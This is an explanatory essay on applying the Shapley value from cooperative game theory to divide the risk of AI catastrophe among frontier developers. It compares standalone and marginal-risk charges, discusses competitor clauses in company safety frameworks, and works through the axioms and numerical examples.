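# Shapley value attribution of jointly produced catastrophic risk to AI developers

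## Jointly produced AI risk and the ways to charge for it

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a jointly produced total among the parties that produced it. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can bring about together. When the rule is applied to AI, the total is the risk of a catastrophe, and the players are the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. The developers' shares add up to the whole risk.

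A catastrophe here means harm on the largest scale, such as a pandemic from an engineered pathogen or a loss of human control over AI systems. Several developers can contribute to the same catastrophe. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon can use whichever company's model will provide it, and may get further with two models than with one. A public authority that wants to keep the overall chance of catastrophe below some limit needs to know how much of that chance each developer is responsible for. That amount is the developer's charge, whether or not the developer has to pay any money.

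Numerical limits on risk are common in older industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. These limits apply to one aircraft or one plant, and its operator can mostly estimate the risk without knowing what other operators are doing, which AI developers often can't do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that a limit for AI might require that a system not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals using it to cause a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. That increase has to be measured from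 a baseline, and a developer's result depends heavily on whether the baseline already includes its competitors' systems.

### Coalition risk, standalone charges and last-in charges

Game theorists handle the problem by considering every possible group of developers. The set of all developers is N, and a coalition S is any subset of N, including the empty set and N itself. The members of a coalition need not have any agreement or contact. The coalition risk v(S) is the risk that an assessor attributes to the developers in S, beyond what remains when no developer is counted. The empty coalition therefore has zero risk, and v(N) is the total risk.

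Two developers form four coalitions, and ten form 1,024. Only the full coalition matches the actual world. The value v of every other coalition describes a world nobody has observed, so the assessor has to decide whether the missing developers are absent, present but careful, or replaced by others.

Suppose developers A and B have each released a model that can guide an attacker through building the same weapon, and an attacker needs only one such model. Either developer alone would create a 6% risk of catastrophe, and the two together still create a 6% risk.

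One way to charge the developers is by the risk each would create if it were the only one. This standalone charge is v({A}) for developer A. Each developer's charge is 6%, so the charges sum to 12%, twice the actual risk.

The other obvious way is the last-in charge, which is the risk that would disappear if one developer dropped out and all the others stayed. For A, this is v(N) minus the coalition risk of everyone except A. Without A, B's model is still available, so the risk stays at 6% and A's last-in charge is zero. B's is zero for the same reason. If the authority had set its limit at 5%, the risk would exceed the limit, but no developer would be responsible for any of it under this method.

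Both charges are correct answers to real questions. They just aren't answers to the question of how to divide 6% between two companies. How far they miss depends on how the risks combine:

| How the risks of A and B combine | Total risk | Sum of standalone charges | Sum of last-in charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either developer alone creates the same 6% risk | 6% | 12% | 0% |
| Each developer creates a separate, independent 6% risk | 11.64% | 12% | 11.28% |
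| The 6% risk exists only when both are present | 6% | 0% | 12% |

The 11.64% is one minus the chance that neither catastrophe happens, 0.94 × 0.94. With separate risks like these, either method is close enough for most purposes. Problems arise when developers can stand in for one another or when their systems are dangerous only in combination.

### Last-in reasoning in company safety frameworks

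AI companies already use something close to the last-in charge, which they call marginal risk. *Marginal risk is BS*, a polemic against the idea, phrases the developer's question as "how much worse will I make things, if I build one more?", given that others are already building dangerous systems.

The most detailed account of the practice is *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. It defines marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to a baseline, which may be human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. The brief also examines AI companies' safety frameworks, the published policies that set out how a company will assess severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. Thirteen organisations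 had published one by October 2025, and at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

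OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, with more conditions. It would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Meta's framework of February 2025 came closest to a pure last-in test. A model reached the "critical" threshold only if a given threat scenario would not occur without that model. On a literal reading, neither A nor B in the example above would reach it, though Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition. Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks are weaker examples of a last-in test. Both companies measured what a model adds to the tools already available, but Amazon's wording may not count other companies' models among those tools.

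These clauses rest on the sensible idea that expensive safeguards on a model may protect nobody if an equally capable, unprotected one is already on the market. But Williams and colleagues point out that the company must first establish that the competitor's model has the dangerous capability and that its safeguards are weaker. Companies struggle to establish dangerous capabilities even in their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while still unsure whether the model required them. It is also hard to tell whether a competitor's safeguards are weaker, because some are confidential and others don't show in a model's behaviour.

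Even with perfect information, the last-in charge is zero only if attackers know about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the third condition unlikely. For accidents, such as harmful medical advice, the risk probably grows with the number of people exposed, so a second careless company adds victims. For loss of control, they suggest that adding a second risky model could double the probability if each model has a 1% chance of causing it. The case of A and B is therefore extreme, and most plausible for deliberate misuse.

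The practice can also change the baseline it relies on. Suppose that good safeguards at both companies would hold the total risk at 1%, and that one unprotected model is enough to raise it to 6%. If B drops its safeguards, A can correctly calculate that dropping its own would add no further risk. Once both have done so, neither company can reduce the risk by restoring its safeguards alone. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for the rest. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor is meant to prevent this, but a company can keep that promise and still weaken its safeguards almost to its competitor's level.

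### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 review of developers' safety policies, describes two baselines against which a developer can compare a new model. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for instance one with only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline is a world that already contains the most risk-enabling models available, including competitors' models. Developers were inconsistent in specifying which they used. The paper mainly warns of a drift towards post-AI baselines, under which each model can look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

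A pre-AI baseline yields something like a standalone charge, while a post-AI baseline yields the last-in charge of whoever releases next. The cumulative problem therefore differs a little from the problem of A and B. If ten developers released models one after another, each adding half a percentage point to the existing risk, every release would pass a limit of one point per model, but the total would reach 5%. The limit fails because nobody adds up the increments, even though each is accurate and they sum exactly to the total.

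Charging by order of release has another defect. If A releases first, A's model adds 6% and B's adds nothing, so A carries the whole charge. If B had released first, B would carry it. The total is right either way, but of two companies with identical models, one pays everything and the other pays nothing because of a release date.

### The frameworks of 2026

The competitor clauses have changed since the GovAI brief, most of all at Anthropic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July 2026, no longer contains the 2025 clause on lowering safeguards. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from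 what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to those recommendations unilaterally. The company argues that catastrophic risk depends on several developers, so the world could end up less safe if one paused while others moved ahead with weak protections.

This policy still allows last-in reasoning, but with more procedural requirements. Anthropic defines a "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower in light of the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on such an argument to proceed, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from proceeding, and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument plays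 a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its marginal contribution is small, which would at least prevent a last-in charge of zero from hiding a total risk of 6%.

The policy allows more caution than it requires, and Anthropic recently went beyond the requirements. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

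Google DeepMind has kept the comparison with competitors and made it more explicit. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) lists the capabilities and safeguards of other public models among the considerations for accepting a misuse risk. If similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The passage on AI systems that accelerate AI research doesn't list this consideration for deployment safeguards, which fits the GovAI argument that redundancy is more plausible for misuse than for loss of control. Google DeepMind does, however, allow comparison with other developers' protections against model theft in both areas.

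The inconsistency over baselines can arise inside a single company, as it does at OpenAI, which now works with two documents that use different kinds of baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes a tier for models that help novices create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021, a pre-AI baseline. But OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework, to which it added the competitor clause in 2025, as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

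As Williams and colleagues read it, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to permit comparison with openly available models for security risks. It is less clear whether the code permits this for safety risks.

### Where the Shapley proposal comes from

Courts faced a version of this problem long before AI companies did. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who has spent time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at its mine, so every last-in charge is zero. If exposure at a single mine would not have been enough, every standalone charge is also zero, and neither method charges anyone for the illness. Some jurisdictions would still hold each company liable, having abandoned the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened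 without the defendant's conduct. Holding them all liable does not determine each company's share of the harm.

Lloyd Shapley published a general rule for such divisions in 1953, to work out what playing a game is worth to each player. A developer's Shapley charge is the risk it adds when it joins the others, averaged over all the orders in which the developers could join. A and B would each be charged for 3%, and each of the five mines for a fifth of the harm. Economists used the rule to divide the cost of joint facilities, such as an airport runway that serves aircraft of different sizes. Legal scholars used it to divide damages among several wrongdoers, and researchers on bank regulation used it to divide the risk of a financial crisis among the banks that contribute to it.

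AI developers' policies address whether a company may count its competitors' risks in its own favour. Anthropic recognises that the total risk depends on many developers, but its policy has no rule for dividing that risk among them. None of the clauses that Williams and colleagues quote from the six companies has one either.

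## The Shapley value defined and calculated

To calculate Shapley charges, an assessor imagines the developers joining an empty coalition one at a time. A developer's marginal contribution is the change in the coalition's risk when that developer joins. Its charge is the average of its marginal contributions over every possible order of joining, with each order counted equally. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as an unbiased measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

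The orders are hypothetical and don't depend on release dates, so two companies with identical models receive the same charge regardless of which released first.

### Three developers with independent risks

Suppose developers A, B and C could each independently cause a catastrophe, with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10%. These numbers make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real company.

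The risk of catastrophe is 30% for A alone, 20% for B alone, and 10% for C alone. A coalition avoids catastrophe only if every member avoids causing one, so its risk is one minus the product of its members' probabilities of not causing one. For A and B together, that is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. The risk is 37% for A and C, 28% for B and C, and 49.6% for all three.

Three developers can arrive in six orders. The table gives what each developer adds, in percentage points:

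| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 14 | 5.6 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 12.6 | 7 |
| B, A, C | 24 | 20 | 5.6 |
| B, C, A | 21.6 | 20 | 8 |
| C, A, B | 27 | 12.6 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 21.6 | 18 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley charge) | 25.7 | 16.2 | 7.7 |

Every row sums to 49.6 points, so the averages do too. Developers add less when they arrive late, because B adds no risk in cases where A would have caused a catastrophe anyway. B adds 20 points when it arrives first but only 14 when it joins A. Game theorists call a risk with this pattern submodular.

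A's Shapley charge of 25.7 points lies between its standalone charge of 30 and its last-in charge of 21.6. B's Shapley charge of 16.2 likewise lies between its standalone charge of 20 and its last-in charge of 12.6, and C's 7.7 lies between 10 and 5.6. The standalone charges sum to 60 points, which is 10.4 more than the 49.6 to be allocated, and the last-in charges sum to 39.8, which is 9.8 less.

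The missing 9.8 points are the chance that at least two developers would each have caused a catastrophe. Removing just one of them wouldn't have prevented it, so this part of the risk appears in nobody's last-in charge. The Shapley charges divide it equally among the developers involved in each case. There is a 5.4% chance that A and B would both have caused a catastrophe and C would not, so A and B take 2.7 points each. A takes another 1.2 points for the cases it shares with C alone and 0.2 for those it shares with both. Adding these to its last-in charge of 21.6 gives 25.7 again.

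### The formula and its weights

Listing orders soon becomes impractical, since ten developers can arrive in 3,628,800 of them. But a developer's marginal contribution depends only on who is already present, and not on the order in which they came. The assessor can therefore group together all the orders in which the same coalition S precedes developer i. If S has s members and there are n developers in all, the Shapley charge of developer i is

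Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't contain i.

The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The first is the share of all n! orders in which i joins exactly that coalition. In these orders, the s members of S come before i, in any of s! orders, and the other n − s − 1 developers come after i, in any of (n − s − 1)! orders.

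In the example, A can join four coalitions. The empty coalition has a weight of 0!2!/3!, or one third, because A comes first in two of the six orders. The coalition of B and C also has a weight of one third, while B alone and C alone have one sixth each. A's charge is therefore 30/3 + 24/6 + 27/6 + 21.6/3, or 25.7.

A developer is equally likely to arrive in any position, so the coalitions of each size have a combined weight of 1/n. With two developers, the Shapley charge is the average of the standalone charge and the last-in charge, so two companies with interchangeable models split a 6% risk into 3% each. With ten developers, the standalone charge and the last-in charge each have a weight of one tenth, and the other eight tenths are spread over 510 coalitions of intermediate size.

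*Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) describes a close relative of the Shapley value, the Banzhaf power index, which gives every coalition the same weight whatever its size. In the example, this index gives charges of 25.65, 16.15 and 7.65 points. These are almost the same as the Shapley charges, but they sum to 49.45, leaving 0.15 points of risk unassigned.

### Shapley's theorem

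The reason for using the formula is a theorem that Shapley proved in 1953. He began with conditions that a reasonable division should meet and showed that only this rule meets them all. Random arrival is a convenient way to remember the formula, as Bienvenu and colleagues point out, but it does not justify it.

The theorem concerns games, in a technical sense: a game is a set of players together with a number v(S) for every coalition. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, lists four axioms, which read as follows when the players are developers and the numbers are risks:

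- Efficiency: the charges sum exactly to the total risk.
- Symmetry: developers who add the same risk to every coalition have the same charge.
- Null player: a developer that adds no risk to any coalition has a charge of zero.
- Additivity: if the coalition risks in one game are the sums of those in two other games, each developer's charge is also the sum of its charges in those two games.

Shapley's original version had three axioms because it combined efficiency and the null player condition into one. Its symmetry axiom was also slightly stronger, requiring that relabelling the players relabel their charges in the same way. Bienvenu and colleagues checked that the proof works with the weaker symmetry axiom.

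The theorem needs all four axioms. According to the lecture notes *The Shapley value*, dropping symmetry, additivity or the null player condition lets in other rules that divide the total exactly, and dropping efficiency lets in the standalone and last-in charges. The 30/20/10 example shows what some of these rules look like, with charges rounded to a tenth of a point:

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum | Axiom the rule breaks |
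|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley charge | 25.7 | 16.2 | 7.7 | 49.6 | None |
| Standalone charge | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 | Efficiency |
| Last-in charge | 21.6 | 12.6 | 5.6 | 39.8 | Efficiency |
| Fixed order: A, then B, then C | 30 | 14 | 5.6 | 49.6 | Symmetry |
| Equal split | 16.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 49.6 | Null player |
| Split in proportion to standalone charges | 24.8 | 16.5 | 8.3 | 49.6 | Additivity |

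The null player condition does not follow from efficiency, symmetry and additivity. Dividing the total equally among everyone satisfies those three conditions, but it also charges a developer that never adds any risk. Sempere mistakenly remarks that the condition does follow from the other three in *Shapley values*, a popular introduction that recommends the Shapley value to charities and donors who want to measure their own impact.

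The proportional split is probably the rule most people would try first, and in this example it comes within a point of the Shapley charges. It does much worse when developers are dangerous only in combination. It would charge nothing to a developer with no standalone risk, even if a large part of the total risk depended on that developer's presence.

### Why only one rule satisfies the axioms

The proof breaks a game into simple pieces, each a fixed amount of risk that exists only when every member of a particular group is present. The axioms determine how to divide each piece. Developers outside the group make no difference to whether the risk exists, so they are null players and are assigned none of it. Developers inside the group are interchangeable, so by symmetry they are assigned equal shares, and by efficiency those shares sum to the whole amount, so each developer in a group of three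 is assigned a third.

Every game can be written as a sum of pieces like these in exactly one way. With three developers there are seven pieces, one for each non-empty coalition. The assessor calculates their sizes starting with the smallest coalitions. The pieces for A, B and C alone are 30, 20 and 10 points. The pieces for A and B add up to 50, but the coalition risk of A and B is 44, so the piece for A and B together is −6. It is negative because adding the separate risks counts twice the cases in which both developers would have caused a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, the piece for A and C is −3 and the piece for B and C is −2. These six pieces sum to 49 and the total risk is 49.6, so the piece that needs all three developers is 0.6.

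| Piece that needs | Amount | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A and B | −6 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| A and C | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| B and C | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 49.6 | 25.7 | 16.2 | 7.7 |

By additivity, each developer's share in the whole game must be the sum of its shares in the pieces, so at most one rule can satisfy the axioms. The average over orders satisfies them because the marginal contributions sum to the total risk in every order, a null player always contributes zero, interchangeable developers have equal averages, and adding two games adds their marginal contributions.

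### Additivity and separate pathways to catastrophe

The proof relies mostly on additivity, the hardest of the four axioms to defend as fair. Serrano considers it the axiom with the least moral content, more a mathematical convenience than a principle. But it is useful in practice, because it lets an authority divide the risk from each pathway to catastrophe separately and then add up each developer's shares.

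Suppose there are two pathways to catastrophe. The first is an engineered pathogen, for which either A's model or B's model is enough, and the risk is 6%. The second is an accident that can happen only when A's and C's systems interact, and the risk is 2%. If the two catastrophes cannot both occur, the total risk is 8%. A and B split the first risk equally, at 3 percentage points each, and A and C split the second, at 1 point each. The total shares are therefore 4 points for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The assessor would get the same answer by working out the combined risk for every coalition and averaging each developer's contribution over all six orders, but would first need pathogen experts and accident experts to produce a joint model.

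The probabilities of different catastrophes don't always add up. If two catastrophes are independent and each has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 19%, so the assessor has to subtract the charges for the 1% chance that both occur. Expected harm is easier to handle because the expected deaths from two pathways add up, as long as the assessor counts no death twice.

*The Shapley value* makes a related distinction. Additivity is desirable when v is an expected value, since one would want to add what happens in different states of the world. The charges in the 30/20/10 example also split each overlap equally for this reason, because each combination of developers who would have caused a catastrophe is a state of the world with its own small game. Additivity is more doubtful when combining two games changes how the players behave. For example, a company's only safety team may protect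 against pathogens less well if it also has to prevent accidents. Adding two risk estimates that each assume the team's full attention would then understate the total.

The charges are also easy to calculate when the assessor is unsure which risk model is right. If A's charge is 25.7 points under one model and 20 under another, and the assessor finds the two equally plausible, A's charge is the average, 22.85 points. *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions* (2010), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, lists easy handling of model uncertainty among the advantages of its game-theoretic method for dividing risk among banks.

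### Young's theorem

Marginal contributions appear in Shapley's result, but none of his axioms, except perhaps the null player condition, suggests that they should matter. The economist H. Peyton Young started from marginal contributions instead, which removes the need for the additivity axiom.

In *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, Young (1985) replaced additivity and the null player condition with monotonicity, which requires that a player's allocation not fall if the game changes so that the player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry. In an earlier version, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) observed that the proof works with a weaker condition in place of monotonicity, that a player's allocation depend only on that player's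 own marginal contributions.

The proof uses the same simple pieces as Shapley's. de Clippel and Serrano (2007), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, give a version that builds up from games with few pieces to games with many. In a game with no risk, symmetry and efficiency give everyone a charge of zero. If a developer C doesn't belong to every piece of a game, deleting the pieces C doesn't belong to leaves C's marginal contributions unchanged, and therefore C's charge too. The resulting game has fewer pieces, so the earlier steps have already settled C's charge in it. This settles the charge of every developer except those that belong to all the pieces. Those developers are interchangeable, so they divide the remaining charge equally.

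Young's 1982 proof covers games in which a merged group is worth at least as much as its parts combined. That would exclude the 30/20/10 example, where A and B create 50 points of risk separately but 44 together. The proof by de Clippel and Serrano has no such restriction.

A regulator may find Young's monotonicity condition easier to accept than additivity, because it amounts to charging each developer only for what it adds. Monotonicity is also attractive when a developer improves. If A reduces its probability of causing a catastrophe from 30% to 20%, its contribution to every coalition falls, and its charge drops from 25.7 points to about 17.1.

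B's charge rises from 16.2 to about 17.1, although B has done nothing differently. A now causes fewer of the catastrophes that B would also have caused, so B adds 16 points when it joins A, up from 14. The increase is therefore consistent with Young's condition.

The game theorist Roger Myerson derived the same rule in a third way, which *The Shapley value* also describes. He required that any two players affect each other's allocations equally. Without B, A's charge would be 28.5 points, so B's presence lowers it by 2.8. Without A, B's charge would be 19 points, and A's presence also lowers it by 2.8. The Shapley value is the only rule that divides the total exactly and always meets this condition.

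### What uniqueness proves

Under these theorems, anyone who accepts every axiom in one of the sets, and accepts v as the right description of the risk, must accept the Shapley charges. The theorems don't justify the axioms themselves, so someone who rejects an axiom need not accept the charges. For example, a person who thinks a reckless company should answer for more than a careful one that adds the same risk will reject symmetry.

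In *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, Neyman (1989) shows that the axioms need to hold only for the game in question and for games built by adding and subtracting its subgames. A subgame is the same risk with some of the developers left out, so an authority that has estimated every coalition risk has already described all the subgames. This result largely answers the objection that the axioms cover every conceivable game, while an authority has only one risk to divide and no reason to care how its rule would treat imaginary cases.

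The choice of v is a more serious limitation, because none of the axioms determines it. Bienvenu and colleagues met this problem in database research, where computer scientists use the Shapley value to measure how far each entry in a database is responsible for the answer to a query. Earlier work had given a set of entries a value of 1 if it was enough to produce the answer and 0 otherwise. Bienvenu and colleagues proposed a family of different measures and proved that each is also a Shapley value, but of a different game, so Shapley's theorem doesn't make the earlier measure the only reasonable one. They add that additivity makes no sense for yes-or-no games, since two answers of 1 sum to 2.

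An AI regulator could face the same choice. Suppose it has set a limit of 25% on the total risk in the 30/20/10 example and wants to know who is responsible for exceeding it. It could give each coalition a value of 1 if its risk is above 25% and 0 if it isn't. A exceeds the limit alone, while B and C exceed it only with another developer. A's arrival takes the risk over the limit in four of the six orders, B's in one, and C's in one. A therefore bears two thirds of the responsibility for the breach, and B and C bear a sixth each.

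When the authority divides the risk itself, the shares are 51.8% for A, 32.7% for B and 15.5% for C. B's share of the risk is about twice C's, although its share of the breach is no larger. Serrano gives a more extreme example from politics. In a 100-seat parliament, two parties hold 48 seats each and four parties hold one seat each. Each one-seat party has a tenth of the voting power, because its vote often completes a majority.

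Both divisions of responsibility in the AI example are Shapley values calculated from the same three probabilities. The authority must decide whether to divide the risk or the breach before applying the theorem. It must also settle what the developers outside a coalition are doing, because de Clippel and Serrano show that the standard axioms no longer determine a single rule when a coalition's value depends on how outsiders organise themselves.

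## Efficiency: charges that sum to the total risk

The efficiency axiom requires the developers' charges to sum exactly to the total risk, v(N).

AI researchers already use the Shapley value because of this property, though not to divide risk among developers. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the risk of an extreme event, measured above a safe baseline, among the individual actions of interacting agents. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the extra cyberattack risk from AI among the factors in each of its risk models.

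Economists who study cost sharing usually call exact summation "budget balance". The axiom's name, "efficiency", is misleading because economic efficiency is a separate goal, getting the greatest total benefit after costs. Moulin and Shenker (1996) compare the two goals in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs* for users who share the cost of a network. No charging rule can achieve both goals in every case while also ensuring that each user always does best by stating truthfully what access is worth to them.

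Suppose a connection costs $6 whether one or two people use it. Access is worth $5 to one person and $2.90 to the other, so connecting both is worthwhile. The Shapley value charges each person $3. The second person declines, which leaves the first to pay the full $6, so the first declines too and nobody is connected. The economically efficient rule connects both and charges each person the part of the $6 that exceeds what access is worth to the other. The first pays $3.10 and the second pays $1, which leaves $1.90 unpaid. Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and Shenker point out in *Sharing the Cost of Multicast Transmissions* that this rule never collects more than the cost and often collects nothing.

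Charges for AI risk can similarly satisfy the efficiency axiom when the risk is far greater than the benefits could justify.

### Why last-in charges miss the total

With two developers, A's last-in charge is v(N) − v({B}) and B's is v(N) − v({A}). Together they come to

2v(N) − v({A}) − v({B})

which differs from the total risk by v(N) − v({A}) − v({B}). If the risk is submodular, the two developers create less risk together than the sum of what they create separately. The difference is then negative, and the last-in charges sum to less than the total. If the risk is supermodular, the difference is positive and they sum to more.

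For larger groups, the proof adds the developers one at a time. Whatever the order, their marginal contributions sum to v(N). A developer's last-in charge is its marginal contribution when all the others are already present. If risk is submodular, this is the smallest marginal contribution the developer can make, so the last-in charges sum to at most v(N). If risk is supermodular, it is the largest, so they sum to at least v(N).

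Shapley charges avoid both errors, for groups of developers as well as for single ones. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (2016) gives the general result that, when risk is submodular, no group's combined charge exceeds the risk the group would create by itself. In the 30/20/10 example, A and B are together charged 41.9 points, which is less than the 44 points of risk they would create without C and more than the 39.6 points that would disappear if both left.

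When epidemiologists attribute disease to several causes, the percentages can sum to more than 100. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* gives the example of heart disease caused by a combination of smoking, inactivity and too little fruit and vegetables, where the same case counts towards all three. Such percentages can show how much illness an anti-smoking programme could prevent, but they can't be used to divide a bill.

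Last-in charges can also sum to the right total by coincidence. Suppose that in the earlier example, the pathogen risk, which requires only A's or B's model, and the accident risk, which requires both A's and C's systems, are each 6%, for a total of 12%. The last-in charges are 6 points for A, zero for B and 6 for C, which sum to 12. But B is charged nothing for the pathogen risk, even though it contributes as much to that risk as A does. The Shapley charges are 6 points for A, 3 for B and 3 for C.

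An authority could instead multiply all the last-in charges by the same factor so that they sum to the total risk. In the 30/20/10 example, this gives 26.9, 15.7 and 7.0 points, fairly close to the Shapley charges. Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025), in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, include this method in their review of how banks divide risk among their business units, but they warn that it becomes unstable when last-in charges are small. It fails entirely for two developers with interchangeable models, because both last-in charges are zero and no factor can bring them to the total of 6%.

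### Using the charges with a risk limit

When the charges sum exactly to the total risk, an authority charges for every part of the risk exactly once. Suppose the limit in the 30/20/10 example is 45%. The last-in charges sum to only 39.8 points, so an authority that added them up would wrongly conclude that the developers were within the limit. If the limit were 55%, an authority that added up the standalone charges would get 60 points and wrongly conclude that the developers had breached it.

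The authority could also divide its limit into quotas, one for each developer. If every developer's Shapley charge is within its quota, the total risk is within the limit. Last-in charges don't guarantee this, because two developers with interchangeable models would both meet a quota of zero even if the total risk exceeded the limit.

The axiom doesn't help the authority decide what the limit should be, because charges can sum exactly to a total risk of 10% or of 0.1%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks. Even in a scenario where companies and governments adopt cost-effective mitigations, respondents put the probability of catastrophe above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five.

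In the same survey, the experts assigned primary responsibility for most of the risks both to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. If N contains only developers, the efficiency axiom attributes all of v(N) to them, including any part that a competent regulator would have prevented.

The charges also don't determine how far each developer must cut its risk. In the 30/20/10 example, A could bring the total down to 35.2% by cutting its probability from 30% to 10% while the others did nothing. The developers could also reach that total with probabilities of about 20.2%, 13.2% and 6.5%. B couldn't reach it alone even by shutting down, because A and C would still create a 37% risk. The best choice depends on the cost of each cut, which v doesn't include.

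In *Allocating Systemic Risk to Individual Institutions*, Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009) simulated ten banks of equal size, half of them more exposed than the rest to shocks that hit the whole system. Raising every bank's capital from 4% to 4.47% of its assets reduced the average loss in the worst outcomes from 12.5 to 10 cents per dollar. Setting capital at 4.8% for the more exposed banks and 3.7% for the others made the two groups' Shapley charges equal and achieved the same reduction with less capital overall.

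In a second simulation, where the banks also differed in size, equalising the charges relative to size took more capital than a uniform requirement (5.03% against 4.83%), so equalising the charges is not always the better policy.

### How one developer's cut affects the others

If A does cut its probability from 30% to 10%, every charge changes:

| | A's charge | B's charge | C's charge | Total risk |
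|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A's cut | 25.7 | 16.2 | 7.7 | 49.6 |
| After A's cut | 8.6 | 18.1 | 8.6 | 35.2 |

A's charge falls by about 17.1 points, but the total falls by only 14.4. Since the charges must sum to the total, the combined charges of B and C rise by the difference, 2.7 points, although neither has changed anything.

B's charge rises by nearly 1.9 points because its risk now overlaps less with A's, as also happened with A's smaller cut to 20%. The chance that B is the only developer to cause a catastrophe rises from 12.6% to 16.2%, and B is charged for all of that. Its share of the cases that involve other developers falls from 3.6 points to about 1.9.

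B could reasonably complain that its charge has risen by more than a tenth because a competitor became safer. But B has always had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its charge had been reduced because A was so dangerous. A's improvement removes part of that reduction. B is still charged less than its standalone 20 points, and would be charged 19 even if A disappeared.

I think the reply is right about what the charge measures.

 

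Protecting B from the increase would also be more unfair than the increase itself. After the cut, A and C both have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and are otherwise identical. If B and C kept their old charges of 16.2 and 7.7 points, A's charge would be the remaining 11.3 points, well above C's for the same risk. That would break the symmetry axiom and penalise A for having once been more dangerous.

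Last-in charges wouldn't protect B either, because B's last-in charge rises from 12.6 to 16.2 points, about twice the increase in its Shapley charge. Only B's standalone charge stays the same.

The complaint is stronger when a charge has legal consequences. If each developer had a quota of 17 points, A's cut would make the world safer but push B over its quota. An authority could avoid this by fixing quotas only after it knows every developer's plans, or by giving B time to adjust.

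Bank regulators would face the same effect. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, simulated a system in which three big banks held 40% of the business and small banks held the rest. Splitting the small banks' business among 25 banks instead of five reduced the average loss in the worst outcomes from 9.8 to about 9.2 cents per dollar. But the big banks' combined charge rose from a little over 4 cents to 6.3, because the remaining extreme losses depended more on them.

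The effect reverses when risk is supermodular. If a 6% risk exists only when A's and B's systems interact, and A halves it by making its own system safer, both charges fall from 3 points to 1.5, so B gets half the credit for A's work.

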